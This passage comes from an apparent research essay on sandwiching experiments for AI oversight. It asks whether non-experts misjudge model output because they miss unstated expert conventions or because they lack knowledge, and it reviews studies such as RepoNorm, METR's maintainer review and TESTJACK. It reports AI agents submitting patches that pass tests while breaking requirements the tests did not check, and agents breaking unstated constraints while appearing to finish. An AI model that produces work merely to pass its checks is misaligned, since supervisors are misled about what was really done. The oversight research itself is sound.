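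In practice, the experts would find this difficult. They apply many of their conventions without noticing, so they can't simply decide to leave them out. The users' statements would also be incomplete, so the experts would have to guess whether an omission reflected a preference or an oversight.

### The person who will use the work

In most sandwiching experiments, the participants have no personal need for the result. A company hires them to supervise a model, and they will never treat the patient or maintain the library. Their reading of the task has no special authority just because they instruct the model, and neither does an expert's just because she knows the subject.

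It makes more sense to start with the person who will use the work. An emergency physician will read the one-liner and act on it, so physicians' norms should be the standard, even if the participant doesn't know them. A story for the general public should satisfy general readers. Medical advice is a harder case, because the patient will use it but can't foresee everything that might go wrong. She can say what she wants the advice for, but a doctor can better judge which warnings she would want if she knew the risks.

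Some work has several users with different needs. In the Jinja task, one person wants the new option, but the maintainers have to look after it for years. Experimenters could ask for a separate verdict on behalf of each. A reviewer who approved the patch would then be right that the option worked as described but wrong that the project could accept it.

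## Whether stating the conventions closes the gap

If non-experts fall short partly because they don't know what experts expect, their work should improve when somebody tells them. Testing this requires a written list of those expectations, which is hard to get because experts leave out a lot when they describe their own work.

### What surgeons leave out

*Cognitive task analysis* is a set of interview methods for drawing out knowledge that experts use but don't mention. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) used it to interview six trauma surgeons about cricothyrotomy, an operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open a patient's airway. They asked each surgeon about the goal of the operation, the equipment, every action and decision, and the standard for doing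 it well. They then merged the answers into one document and sent it back to the surgeons for correction.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much surgeons omit when they teach the same operation. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it, interviewed them and three other surgeons, and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In their interviews, they covered 44% of the steps when they first described the operation freely, and 66% after the interviewer prompted them.

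*Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark) gives a similar general figure, about 70% of decisions, but in a course description. The 73% above comes from a list of only five decisions. It is also based on transcripts, so a step that a surgeon demonstrated without describing would have counted as omitted.

Most of these steps are knowledge rather than conventions. A trainee can know exactly what the result should be and still not know how to make the incision. But the usual explanation for the omissions is that after years of practice, people carry out steps automatically and no longer notice them, and experts apply tacit conventions in much the same way. If an experimenter asked one expert to write down her criteria, the list would probably have large gaps. Several experts would produce a longer list, but it would still omit any criteria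 that none of them thought to mention.

Campbell and colleagues turned their interviews into teaching materials and tested them on 26 medical students and trainee surgeons. Twelve learned the operation from the new materials, and 14 had the usual lecture, demonstration and practice. Five surgeons then used a checklist to score each participant's operation on a model, without knowing which group the participant was in. The group taught with the new materials averaged 17.8 out of 19, and the other group averaged 15.1. Their scores on a written knowledge test did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

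The checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials, so the first group had in effect studied the marking scheme. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about surgical skill, but it is useful here because it suggests that people who learn the experts' criteria come closer to meeting them. The evidence is thin, though, because the groups were small, one of the paper's tables gives different group sizes from the text, and the first group's instructor was one of the surgeons interviewed. The trainees also practised the steps, so they learned how to perform them as well as which ones the examiners wanted.

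### Finding a project's rules in its code

Software projects keep a record of what past contributors did, which offers another way to write conventions down. RepoNorm, a system built by He and colleagues, reads a project's files and compiles its norms before anyone has set a particular task.

The system first searches the project's instructions, documentation, settings and automated workflows for rules that somebody has already written. A language model extracts each rule along with the files it covers, its conditions and its exceptions. A second check then compares the extracted rule with the original wording. For example, if a guide tells contributors to use the tool pytest for new tests, the system should not apply that rule to old tests.

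It then looks for unwritten rules. Jinja has functions called filters, which transform data in a template, for instance by picking the first item in a list or adding up its numbers. Two of them, `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. A language model might guess from these that every filter that reduces a list to a single value does the same.

RepoNorm tests such guesses by listing the functions in the relevant file and checking what each one does. Here `last`, `min` and `max` fit the guess, but two other filters don't. Given an empty list, `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join`, which combines items into one piece of text, returns an empty piece of text. RepoNorm therefore narrows the guess to filters that select one of the items they receive, then checks the code again. Because `min` and `max` share some code, it doesn't count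 them as independent evidence.

A final check decides whether to accept a rule, reject it or leave it for a person to review. If the current code doesn't settle a question, RepoNorm can also use the project's history. When Jinja's developers moved the asynchronous versions of the filters into the same file as the ordinary ones, they kept the undefined value for empty lists, which supports the rule. Accepted rules go into short pages arranged by the files they apply to, and a coding agent chooses which pages to read.

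A maintainer could follow the rule about empty lists for years without putting it into words. If asked, she might well give the broad version, because she would never be tempted to apply it to `sum`. A newcomer who followed that version would break a working filter. Counterexamples supply the limits that an expert leaves out, but only where there is enough past work to check.

### What the rules changed

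He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six Python projects, using three lightweight models. Each model attempted every task under three conditions: with no added guidance, with general documentation generated by a system called CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's rules. The researchers ran tests to see whether each patch worked, and separately checked whether it followed whichever of 160 norms applied to it.

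They distinguished two kinds of norm. *Contribution norms* concern tests, documentation, changelog entries, notes in the code, style and type labels. *Behavioural norms* concern how the code runs and fits with other code. Each table cell gives the percentages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in that order.

| Percentage | No added guidance | General documentation | RepoNorm's rules |
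|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution norms followed | 34 / 32 / 25 | 35 / 29 / 26 | 49 / 43 / 33 |
| Behavioural norms followed | 96 / 95 / 88 | 95 / 93 / 88 | 96 / 94 / 90 |
| Norms followed that the task didn't state | 52 / 50 / 43 | 52 / 49 / 43 | 61 / 56 / 50 |
| Patches that worked | 60 / 45 / 31 | 67 / 45 / 37 | 69 / 52 / 36 |
| Patches that worked and followed every norm | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4 / 1 / 1 | 8 / 5 / 2 |

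Compared with no guidance, the rules raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model (a relative increase of 31.64% to 45.44%). For norms that the task description left out, the gain was 6 to 9 points (11.34% to 17.69% in relative terms). The share of working patches also rose by 6 to 9 points, but those differences were not statistically significant. All three models improved, so the rules may have helped somewhat here too, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

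The second view predicts this pattern. The models were the same in every condition, and they could already write a changelog entry, as the agent in the `groupby` task surely could. If they had broken the contribution norms because they lacked skill, a list of rules would have made little difference, so at least some of their failures must have come from not treating the extra work as part of the task.

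The agents with no added guidance could open the project's contribution guide, so RepoNorm didn't necessarily give agents new information. It may have helped by showing a rule to an agent that hadn't looked for it, or that had read it and not acted on it. In that respect the agents resemble the reviewer who knows that Jinja keeps a changelog but doesn't think of it.

Most contribution norms went unmet even with RepoNorm's rules, and at best 10 of the 121 patches both worked and followed every norm. RepoNorm had found only some of the norms, so the remaining failures shouldn't be attributed to a lack of skill. Its rules fully covered 35 of the 160 norms and partly covered another 28. A larger set, which included borderline rules that a model had approved, covered 125 at least partly but contained more errors. The coding agents weren't given the larger set, so we don't know how much of the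 gap would remain if an agent had nearly all the norms in writing.

The scoring is also imperfect. The researchers compiled the list of norms themselves, with help from AI models. Their documentation checks tested only whether an agent had made the relevant kind of change, so misleading documentation could pass. The gains in contribution norms remained when these checks were excluded, but each model attempted each task only once per condition.

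### Instruction files for coding agents

Many developers now write such rules by hand in a file for coding agents, usually called `AGENTS.md`. More than 60,000 public software projects have one. RepoNorm cites a study of these files that at first seems to contradict its own result.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written an AGENTS.md file. The agents worked with the developers' file, a model-generated file, or no file. They solved an average of 2.4% more tasks with the developers' file than with no file, and 2% fewer with the generated one. Neither difference was statistically significant. On another 300 tasks from well-known projects, generated files made almost no difference to how many tasks the agents solved. Generated files also raised the cost of running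 the agents by more than 20%.

The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned a particular tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code.

The study was unlikely to detect the benefit of stating conventions, for two reasons. First, Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original task descriptions too vague to test, so they had a model rewrite them to spell out the expected behaviour. This removed much of the vagueness that a written convention could have resolved. Second, they scored patches only by running tests, and they wanted tests that any correct solution would pass. An agent that read about the changelog in `AGENTS.md` and added an entry would have got no credit for it. As in RepoNorm, agents did more of what the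 rules required without clearly solving more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for unusual practices that an agent couldn't otherwise know about.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) reached a similar result with two agents and 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed the hidden tests in 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with the full `AGENTS.md`. OpenAI's Codex passed in 59% without the file and 57% with it. The study was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time.

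Khatri also examined attempts that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one task, the code had to renew a user's login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a failure and then tried again. Khatri calls this a poor design choice, but the agent could also have thought that the developers only wanted the code to recover from the failure. The tests reject the patch under either explanation. A sentence asking for early renewal would have helped to distinguish them, but a project's general guidance file wouldn't normally include one.

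### Rules for a reviewer

The agents in all these studies wrote code, but a participant in a sandwiching experiment has to judge someone else's work, which is closer to code review. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested an AI reviewer with and without a project's written rules. The test included code changes that broke a rule and harmless ones that the reviewer should not flag. With the rules, the reviewer reported 98% of the problems it was supposed to find, while a baseline version reported 58.3%.

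Such a large difference suggests that many of the reviewer's misses happened because it hadn't been told what to look for. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and Srikanth doesn't give the number of cases. The test also counted violations of the same rules the reviewer had been given, so we would expect the rules to help. The reviewer made unnecessary comments when the rules were broad, and Srikanth advises developers to write a few narrow ones and state what a contributor may safely do instead.

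Other work also suggests that a longer list of requirements isn't always better. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested two methods of choosing which requirements to include in a prompt. Both improved accuracy, with a gain of 4.8%, and one could also make the prompt 43% shorter. An experimenter telling non-experts about a field's conventions would also have to choose which ones to include, because people can overlook a rule in a long list as easily as a model can.

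### Expert standards outside software

Outside software, most relevant work concerns *rubrics*, written lists of criteria for judging a piece of work. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, develops them through interviews based on cognitive task analysis. As Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, its interviewers show experts real AI output and ask what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds. Staff then look for reasoning that several experts share and turn it into standards with rating scales. A separate group of experts applies the standards to more output, and their ratings become the reference for an automated judge.

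Goldfarb and colleagues tested this on AI-written news answers. When two experts used the standards to rate how neutral the answers were, their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two measures of source quality, it was 0.83 and 0.69. The company's automated judges matched the experts' shared verdicts on source quality much better than ordinary AI models did.

The written standards may not explain all of the improvement, because each judge also learned from examples. The developers repeatedly adjusted it until its ratings resembled the experts' ratings. Forum AI was also evaluating its own method. The people who applied the standards were experts, so their agreement doesn't show whether the standards would help non-experts. Goldfarb and colleagues take the first view, arguing that non-specialists can't reliably judge this kind of work because they lack the knowledge.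 Giving lay raters the same standards would have been a good way to test this.

Experts may also need help to write a rubric. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching specialists worked on the evaluation criteria with the developers. The specialists knew what good teaching advice was, but some struggled to design criteria, partly because they knew little about how AI models work. The dietitians described earlier had a related difficulty. They asked for understandable answers only after reading some that weren't.

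Fuller instructions seem to help models with professional work more generally. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience, and found that models did better when they had more context. But context can include facts about a client or project as well as the conventions of the occupation, so this finding fits both the first view and the second.

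None of these studies, nor any of the sandwiching experiments described so far, measured whether a rubric brings lay judges closer to experts. The closest is the study in which freelancers researched difficult questions, half of them with a list of points to check. The list made no difference to their accuracy, but a model had written it, and the questions had fixed answers, so the freelancers already knew what counted as a successful answer.

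### A rubric also teaches facts

If a later experiment found that non-experts agreed with experts much more often when they had a rubric, a defender of the first view could reply that the rubric had taught the non-experts something about the subject.

OpenAI's code-review rules illustrate the problem. Srikanth describes a notification called `rawResponseItem/completed`, which one part of Codex sends to others. The developers had marked it as experimental, so a reviewer could reasonably see renaming it as harmless tidying. But another OpenAI product, Codex Cloud, was listening for that exact name and would have stopped receiving it. The project therefore has a rule that reviewers should look for changes that would break such notifications, even experimental ones.

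This rule gives the reviewer a missing fact, though it looks like a codebase convention. She would always have agreed that a patch shouldn't break another product, but she didn't know that another product depended on the name. Once she has read the rule, she will catch the mistake. Similarly, a lay user might already want advice that steers people away from sugary cereals. If a rubric gave her a dietitian's limit for added sugar, she could reject bad advice without changing her mind about what good advice is.

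Research on surgical training supports the objection. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, covers five studies that measured trainees' knowledge of a procedure before and after they learned it from materials based on expert interviews. All five reported a significant improvement. The studies had no comparison groups, so other teaching might have worked just as well. Still, they suggest that experts' written accounts convey knowledge along with standards.

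If a rubric didn't help, the result would be ambiguous too. The non-experts might still lack knowledge, or the rubric might have left out the criteria that mattered, as the surgeons did when they taught. The non-experts also might not have applied the rubric. In the study of economists, no more than about a third of the teams applied every part of a written definition, even though they were experts.

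The objection is weaker when a convention contains very few facts about the subject. Someone who learns that Jinja requires a changelog entry has learned one of the criteria for the task but hasn't become a better programmer. The changelog rule therefore isn't missing knowledge, which was defined at the start as what a person still lacks once she knows the criteria. Most of the contribution norms that He and colleagues studied are like this, so their result is better evidence of a reading difference than OpenAI's test.

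Their comparison with CodeWiki also helps, because CodeWiki gave the agents a lot of information about the same projects in another form. With that documentation, two of the three models produced more working patches, although the differences could be due to chance. None of them followed noticeably more contribution norms. If the agents had mainly needed to know more about the code, the documentation should have helped them follow those norms too. The comparison is only a rough control, because RepoNorm's pages may have contained particular facts that CodeWiki's did not. A later section describes a stricter control. The AI agents could also already write tests and documentation, whereas a human non-expert who learned that a project required tests might still be unable to write them.

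## Whether AI models supply the conventions unasked

Participants in a sandwiching experiment judge a model's work, so their scores depend on both the model's interpretation of the task and their own. The agent that did not edit Jinja's changelog seems to have interpreted its task much as an outsider would, so a non-expert with the same interpretation would have approved its patch.

A model that interprets the task as experts do can lead a participant into the opposite mistake. Suppose someone asks whether a cinnamon cereal is a good choice, and the model asks what they usually eat, as a dietitian might. A lay participant who expected a list of ingredients could find this evasive and mark it down. If dietitians provide the reference judgement, the participant's verdict counts as an error, even though she understood everything in the reply.

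Participants might also learn the conventions from such a model. If the agent had edited `CHANGES.rst`, the reviewer would have seen that file in the patch and could have looked for it in the next one. Her later verdicts would have improved without her learning any Python. The experimenters might have credited their oversight method with an improvement that came from the model's default behaviour.

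### Requirements left out of the prompt

*What Prompts Don't Say* measures these defaults most directly. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), the researchers collected 20 requirements that a developer might have, such as warning travellers about the weather. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 and checked how often the models' outputs met each requirement, stated or not.

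In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But on average, they met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out than when the prompt stated it, and in the worst case 93.1% less often.

The models did much better on some kinds of requirement than on others. They almost always met 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. The figure was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as including a reminder about visas if the trip is international.

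Many expert conventions are conditional in this way. An emergency physician wants the one-line patient summary to mention an old heart-rhythm disorder when it could explain today's fall, but may not otherwise. If the result carries over to professional work, models will tend to produce documents that look right to a non-expert but lack the details an expert would check for.

This result may not apply to a profession's conventions, because the study didn't test those. The researchers took the requirements from existing prompts and from a language model's suggestions, then kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important. Of the models tested, o3-mini was the best at guessing unstated requirements, and it met 44.7% of them almost every time. Those models, which also included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old, so current models may well meet more.

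The findings on stability matter more for sandwiching. How often a model met a requirement depended much more on the rest of the prompt when the requirement was unstated than when it was stated. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance also fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

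Suppose a team repeats a sandwiching experiment after such an update, and the new version no longer adds a warning that experts expect. Participants who don't know the warning is expected still approve the work, but the experts now reject it. The expert–novice gap has grown, even though the participants know as much as they did the first time.

### Expectations an agent has to look for

Agents can often find out what a user expects by examining their surroundings. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether they do so on a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is playing in stereo, and its sound balance is set well to the right. A good agent therefore has to switch the audio to mono, centre the balance, and then restart the podcast, because switching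 to mono pauses it. The request mentions none of this, but the agent can check all the settings.

The benchmark has 205 such scenarios, usually with three to five criteria each, and an agent must meet all of a scenario's criteria to pass it. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, although it met an average of 72.7% of the criteria in each. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%.

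These percentages don't measure how often models miss unstated expectations in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised scenarios to make them harder, discarded any that all the leading models they tried could pass, and didn't let agents ask the user anything. Their examination of 156 partly successful attempts is more informative. The agents could have discovered what they needed, but they often acted without looking. Some changed a main setting but missed others it depended on. The Jinja agent may have failed in a similar way, since the changelog rule was in a guide it could have opened.

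The scenarios concern everyday expectations, so a non-expert is well placed to catch the mistakes. For example, a listener knows what she wanted and will notice if she can barely hear the podcast in her left ear. A non-expert would have no such sign of an omission that only a maintainer would notice.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 tasks such as scheduling meetings and setting file permissions. Each task came in a complete version and six others that left the goal, context or constraints missing or ambiguous. The study combined five models with four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs. It recorded separately whether an agent finished the task and whether the agent kept to the constraints in the complete version.

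| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without being told the constraints, agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke at least one of them. This seems to be the failure that matters most for sandwiching, because the output looks complete.

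This is weak evidence about conventions, though, because some of the altered instructions were misleading. In one task, where an agent has to find meeting times, the complete instructions forbid it to open protected profiles and validation files. The version with missing constraints drops this ban, removes the warnings from the relevant tool descriptions, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A careful person would probably open the files too, since nothing suggests that she shouldn't.

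The agents' questions are better evidence. Huang and colleagues estimated how much more often agents would have succeeded if those that asked for clarification had received the complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it would have risen only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked. An agent can't get far without a goal, so it has a reason to ask, but it can keep working when a constraint is missing. Analysts who interview customers similarly have little reason to ask when a wrong guess fits everything they already believe.

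### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Unlike these benchmarks, a study METR published in March 2026 compares models' work with the judgement of people who maintain the conventions of a real project. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a Python project. The model succeeds if its fix passes automated tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 tasks and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. For the main analysis, they saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR assumed that they would have rejected the rest. A small check of 27 tasks where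 patches had failed the tests supported this assumption, as the maintainers found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged months or years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

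After this adjustment, the models' scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the variation in their decisions.

A non-expert who relies on the tests would therefore be wrong about roughly half of the patches she approves. METR's study included no human non-experts, so we don't know how many of the faults a non-expert would have found by reading the code.

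### Faults in function and faults in quality

These rejections had several causes. METR asked maintainers to give the main reason for each one:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't solve the problem, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, doesn't follow the project's standards or has similar faults.

Nearly anyone would count the first two reasons for rejection as failures. A user who reports a bug wants it fixed without breaking something else, so a reviewer who misses these faults most likely lacks knowledge or skill. Rejections for code quality, however, involve conventions.

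Test failures and code quality problems changed separately as models improved, so a model can evidently learn to write code that works before it learns to write code that maintainers want to keep. Maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

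We still can't count the broken conventions, because the code-quality category combines them with more general faults, such as verbose code. Any good programmer may dislike verbose code in a project she has never seen, but only someone who knows pytest can tell that a patch departs from how pytest does things.

The study also left out some conventions. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents for proper ones, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches. If the maintainers had applied their normal testing rules, they would probably have rejected more patches.

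The gap between the tests and the maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. We would expect such differences if models miss more conventions in some projects than in others. But Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure may reflect one strict maintainer.

METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability. The review was also artificial, because the projects' automated checks for style and errors weren't available and the maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches.

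The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and several generations have followed it. METR found some sign that scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release. We therefore can't tell from the study whether models learn conventions more slowly than they learn to write working code.

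An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update*, gives a finer breakdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. Of these four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar matters. Only one had a fault in its core function.

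Faults in testing, documentation and formatting were about as common in the four patches that passed the tests as in the 11 that failed. This suggests that writing working code and meeting a project's standards are partly separate abilities, contrary to the strong version of the third view. However, four patches is a very small sample, and the model is old. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, and remarked that telling an agent that documentation was missing might be an easy fix. If so, the agent could have written the documentation had it been told to.

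### When most models miss the same requirement

A missed requirement doesn't prove that a model read the task differently, because models miss stated requirements too. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five programming benchmarks, and found that 34.4% broke a task requirement that the tests hadn't covered. The models that wrote the patches included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026.

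One task was to make a music server keep track of album artwork. The instructions explicitly required a new database column for the image files. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that used the column but never created it, and the patch passed because the only graded test didn't involve the database. Since the requirement was stated, the model's mistake wasn't a failure to supply an unstated convention.

An AI agent looks for such faults by reading the instructions and a patch, then writing new tests for requirements the patch may have broken. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. A second agent checks the tests against the instructions and rejects any that require more than the task does.

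Implicit requirements are harder to handle, because a patch may fail a test for something its author couldn't have known. Yao and colleagues define a prompt as underspecified if the task's author intends some implicit behaviour that a reader can't infer. They can't directly observe what a reader could infer, so they use the models as readers.

A model *skips* a requirement if most of its passing patches for the task fail the new test. Let ρ be the share of models that skip it. If the prompt doesn't state the requirement, the rule is:

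- **ρ is at most 1/2:** the requirement can be inferred, and patches that fail the test are wrong.
- **ρ is more than 1/2:** the requirement is ambiguous. The prompt is at fault, and the patches stand.

Under this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had an underspecified prompt. The rule seems to work well on the two cases Yao and colleagues describe in detail. In one, a text display needed a marker to show whether it was following the newest entries. The prompt didn't define the marker's value when automatic scrolling was off. The reference solution made it false, while all 30 patches made it true whenever the display was at the end. Both readings make sense, and one more sentence in the prompt would have made clear which was intended.

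The rule works less well for an expert convention, such as the repair in Tiktoken that a contributor could have inferred from the existing code. Suppose six models attempt that task, and four of them usually leave the repair out. Then ρ is 4/6, so under the rule the omission counts as a flaw in the prompt and the faulty patches are accepted. If new versions of two of those four models start adding the repair, ρ falls to 2/6 and the same omission counts as an error, even though neither the prompt nor the code has changed.

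This could happen to many conventions. The models in the RepoNorm tests missed most contribution norms when they had no added guidance, so most models would probably skip a large share of them. The rule can also err in the other direction, by counting a custom as inferable because most models learned it from their training data, even if the instructions and the code would give a newcomer no hint of it.

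Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip a requirement without finding it ambiguous. It may recognise the requirement and leave it out because its training rewarded only what tests could check. The software that runs agents also often includes instructions to change as little as possible, which may discourage them from adding a changelog entry that nobody requested. Different models can also misread a requirement in the same way.

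For a benchmark, the rule is a reasonable precaution against penalising a model for failing to guess what the author wanted. It would be a poor way to choose which errors to count in a sandwiching experiment. When most models miss a convention, a non-expert working with one of them is unlikely to hear about it and may approve work that an expert would reject. The rule would exclude these cases, even though they are where the model and its supervisor are most likely to both be wrong. Experienced engineers, like those who reviewed tasks for OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, are better judges of what someone in the field could have inferred.

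## Experiments that could separate a different reading from missing knowledge

A sandwiching experiment could ask participants whether their problem is a different reading of the task or missing knowledge. Zhou and colleagues came close to this when they let users answer a model's questions about a website with "DontCare" or "DontKnow".

Each of their 37 test cases began with a real website. A language model wrote a requirements document describing the site, which stood for what the user wanted. The user opened with a short request, such as one for a Spanish-language news site aimed at readers in Peru. The system split the request into topics, asked multiple-choice or ranking questions about each one, and revised the remaining topics as the answers came in. It then wrote its own requirements document, and another model checked how many of the original requirements the new document met. On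 a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.503 after an ordinary conversation and 0.670 with the new system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.565 to 0.618, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.359 to 0.554.

These gains suggest that structured questions help people express what they want. They can't show whether anyone read the task differently from an expert, because the simulated user already knew all the requirements. It was prompted to treat the requirements document as containing everything the user cared about, and to answer "DontCare" to anything else. A simulated user who followed these rules could never be wrong to answer "DontCare", but a real user could. One human non-expert tried the system on ten cases, but also worked from given requirements.

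The study would be more informative if real non-experts got only the opening request and several web professionals wrote the requirements separately. A "DontCare" about something most of the professionals required would then be evidence of a different reading, and a "DontKnow" would be evidence of missing knowledge. Models may be poor substitutes for people here. Zhou and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 as the simulated user because Claude and GPT-5 couldn't play a non-expert who gives these answers.

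Even then, "DontCare" can hide missing knowledge. A user might give that answer about backups because she doesn't know how easily a site can lose its data. She also can't answer a question that the model never asks. In one of the human cases, the finished document left out a command-line tool that the requirements included, and the score doesn't show whether the person forgot it or had no chance to mention it. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to avoid questions that users answered with "DontCare". That would be a mistake in this experiment, because users and professionals may disagree most about those questions.

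Four other designs could separate the two causes more directly. None of the sandwiching experiments described so far used them.

### Conventions, facts or both

The most direct approach is to give people the missing material and see how much the gap between experts and novices shrinks. Suppose both groups get the same short instruction and decide whether a software project should accept each of 60 patches. The experimenters randomly divide each group into four parts, which get either nothing more, a sheet of the project's conventions, a sheet of facts about the code, or both sheets. A separate panel of maintainers provides the reference judgements. Everyone sees the same finished patches, so a model's output can't reveal a convention to only some participants.

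The hard part is deciding what goes on each sheet. One test is whether a statement would still be true if the maintainers changed their minds about what they wanted. If Jinja's maintainers stopped wanting changelog entries, the changelog rule would lapse, so it is a convention. But Codex Cloud would keep listening for the `rawResponseItem/completed` notification whatever the reviewers wanted, so that is a fact, even though OpenAI put it in a list of review rules. Some statements combine convention and fact, such as the advice to include any history that bears on a patient's complaint. The experimenters would need to put these on a separate sheet or leave them out.

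The sheets should be equally long. Participants who don't get a sheet should read an irrelevant text of the same length, since any extra reading may make people judge more carefully. This is a stricter control than comparing RepoNorm's rules with CodeWiki's documentation, because the experimenters would know exactly which facts each group had.

Some of the patches should have ordinary bugs, and some should have no faults at all. These are needed because a new version of a task can change people's answers without correcting a misreading, as the argument over McGarrigle and Donaldson's teddy bear experiment shows. If the conventions sheet corrected people's reading, they would improve mainly on the patches that break a convention, whereas if it merely made them suspicious, they would reject more patches of every kind, including sound ones.

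If novices lack only knowledge, the facts sheet should shrink the gap and the conventions sheet should have little effect. If they mostly read the task differently, the conventions sheet should shrink the gap more than the facts sheet does. If the strong version of the third view is right, and novices can't use the conventions without the facts, the conventions sheet should help much more when they also have the facts sheet.

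The figures in this table are invented to show how the analysis works. They give the percentage of patches on which participants agreed with the panel.

| Participants received | Experts | Novices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Instruction and conventions | 87 | 68 | 19 |
| Instruction and facts | 86 | 59 | 27 |
| Instruction, conventions and facts | 88 | 75 | 13 |

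By itself, the conventions sheet reduces the gap from 35 to 19, so it seems to be worth 16 points. For people who already have the facts, it reduces the gap from 27 to 13, so it is worth 14. The facts sheet is worth 8 points by itself and 6 for people who already have the conventions. The *Shapley method*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages over the two orders:

- **Conventions:** (16 + 14) ÷ 2 = 15 points
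- **Facts:** (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 points

That leaves 13 of the 35 points unexplained. They may reflect a skill that nobody can learn from a sheet, such as tracing how a piece of code runs. They may also reflect conventions and facts that the people who wrote the sheets forgot to include, a serious possibility given how much the surgeons left out when they taught.

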